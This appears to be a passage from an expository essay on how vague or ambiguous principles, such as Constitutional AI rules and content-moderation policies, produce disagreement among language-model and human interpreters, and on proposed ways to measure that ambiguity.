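Developers already give language models goals in ordinary words. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model criticises and compares answers using a list of principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 56 rules adapted from the list for Anthropic's model Claude. Five other models judged whether answers in real conversations obeyed each rule. For 20 of the rules, the five models failed to agree on more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they failed to agree on more than 85%.

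Some of this disagreement probably arises because the rule hardly applies to the case, rather than because its words are fuzzy or ambiguous. For example, it is hard to say whether advice about a spreadsheet shows a desire to benefit humanity. He et al. note that the training method doesn't check whether a rule applies.

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) worry more about cases where a model shows no disagreement. They use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a model picking one meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones, without the discussion people would normally have to settle the meaning. They include vague terms as well as ambiguous ones, since many words are both. For example, "harmful" can mean physically, emotionally or reputationally harmful, and even if we choose emotional harm, it may be unclear whether a particular remark is bad enough to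 count.

Suppose a moderator asks a model whether a post that mocks someone's singing is harmful. The model may lack information about whether the singer is a child or a friend who enjoys the joke. The moderator can resolve this uncertainty by looking it up. The policy may also be ambiguous about whether hurt feelings count as harm, which its writers can clarify. Even if hurt feelings do count, this much mockery may still be a borderline case. The model could then label it borderline, or the company could set a boundary or act by degree and show the post to fewer people. If the model answers only "yes" or "no", the moderator can't tell which of these problems arose.

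Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss some cases from schools and courts. An Iowa school district asked ChatGPT which library books depicted "sex acts", because a new law prohibited such books. An American judge asked it whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping", which mattered for an insurance claim. Another judge asked it whether it harms a dog to be left in a car for more than an hour when the temperature is 98 degrees. The table sorts these and other cases by what is unclear in each.

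| Case | What is unclear | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" in a policy with no definition | Whether it covers bodies, feelings or reputations | Ambiguous |
| The most "qualified" applicant | Whether it means productivity, leadership or team spirit | Ambiguous |
| "Sex acts" in the Bible | How explicit a passage has to be | Vague |
| A trampoline as "landscaping" | Which definition to use, and whether a trampoline fits it | Both |
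| The dog in the hot car | What the heat does to the dog, and how much suffering counts as harm | Uncertain and vague |
| "Male" or "female" for a gender-neutral name | Who the person is | Uncertain |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues list the gender-neutral name among cases that don't fit neatly into a category. But we could usually learn the person's gender by asking them, so the name is more like the dusk photograph than the wolfdog. A model that labels the name "female" fails to indicate that information is missing, which is a different fault from forcing a borderline case into one category.

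He and colleagues tried two ways of reducing disagreement. One was to tell the models to read the rules narrowly, broadly or by one of ten other principles adapted from the interpretation of laws. This generally made the five models more consistent, though the effect varied by rule. It is a natural remedy for ambiguity because the models then all interpret the rules by the same principle.

In one study, a program rewrote five rules that had produced a lot of disagreement. One model, told to follow each of the twelve principles in turn, stood in for twelve interpreters. Disagreement was measured by entropy, which is 1 when answers split evenly between "yes" and "no". For the rule that an answer must "minimize overall threats to humanity", average entropy fell from 0.41 to 0.03 when the rule was changed to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity".

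The new wording hardly looks more precise, and it introduces the word "harm". The interpreters' agreement doesn't show that the rule has become clear, because one model can give the same verdict twelve times even when a rule is imprecise. Another rewrite changed what the rule requires. The original required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the new rule only forbids them to promote or condone it. An answer about cooking easily satisfies the new rule but doesn't obviously satisfy the old one. Most of the seven people who compared the chosen rewrites with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues accept that consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intention.

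Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that this treats disagreement as noise, when it may come from several defensible moral views. They would worry more if every model gave the same answer, because people could then mistake one view for the only correct one. The objection is fair for "humanity's benefit" but weaker for a rule that people have to follow every day, because they may care more about knowing where the boundary is than about keeping the discussion open.

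A model facing a borderline case could ask what the user means, show several readings side by side, or sometimes decline to choose. A content moderation system can check each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system flags the post as borderline and sends it to the people who write the policy, who have the authority to decide what it covers. But verdicts may also differ because facts are missing or because the model is sensitive to irrelevant wording, and a model may give the same confident verdict every time about a borderline post.

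### Measuring how unclear a rule is

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measure how unclear a rule is by how much people disagree when they apply it. They ask each person whether the rule permits a certain case and whether it prohibits it. The person's judgement x is 1 if the rule only permits the case, 0 if it only prohibits it, and 0.5 if she gives the same answer to both questions. If m is the average of x over all the people, the case's score is

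4 × m × (1 − m)

A case scores 0 when people fully agree and 1 when their answers average 0.5. This score is the sum of how undecided individual people are and how much they differ from each other. A rule's score is the average over many cases.

| Answers | Undecided part | Differing part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 "permitted", 5 "prohibited" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 "permitted", 4 "prohibited", 2 "neither" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
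| 10 "neither" | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two parts separate a group that is evenly split from a group whose members all think the rule leaves wolfdogs open, which a simple count of "yes" and "no" can't do. They don't separate vagueness from ambiguity, because people may disagree about where the category "dog" ends or about which sense of "dog" the rule uses. "Neither" is also the natural answer when a rule doesn't address a case, as in Dong and colleagues' example of a ban on using AI for homework and a student who uses AI to quiz herself.

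Missing facts can raise the score too. If we say only that "a large grey animal" is at the gate, people may disagree because they imagine different animals. We could apply the complete-knowledge test here as well by adding the animal's ancestry to the description and asking again.

Collecting so many judgements is slow, so Dong and colleagues also had language models invent cases and play the part of people with different backgrounds. They compared the results with answers from 30 Americans, who applied each of 20 university speech policies to 20 cases based on real campus disputes. The correlation between the simulated and human scores was 0.48, which they call moderate. When they asked a model directly how ambiguous each policy was, its ratings matched the human scores much less closely. This suggests that working through particular cases helps, but the simulated scores are still too unreliable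 to replace people.

One reason to leave a rule vague is that people who disagree about the details can all support it. Dong and colleagues looked for this effect in four online public consultations, about ride-hailing in Taiwan and climate policy in Austria. Statements with higher simulated vagueness scores did not get more support across opposing groups. In a separate British experiment, where small groups rated statements meant to express their common ground, fewer people strongly agreed with the less clear statements, which hardly won over opponents. These results are correlations, and nobody checked the simulated scores against human judgements on these topics. They are some evidence that people who write a rule can't count on vague wording to win over those who disagree with them.
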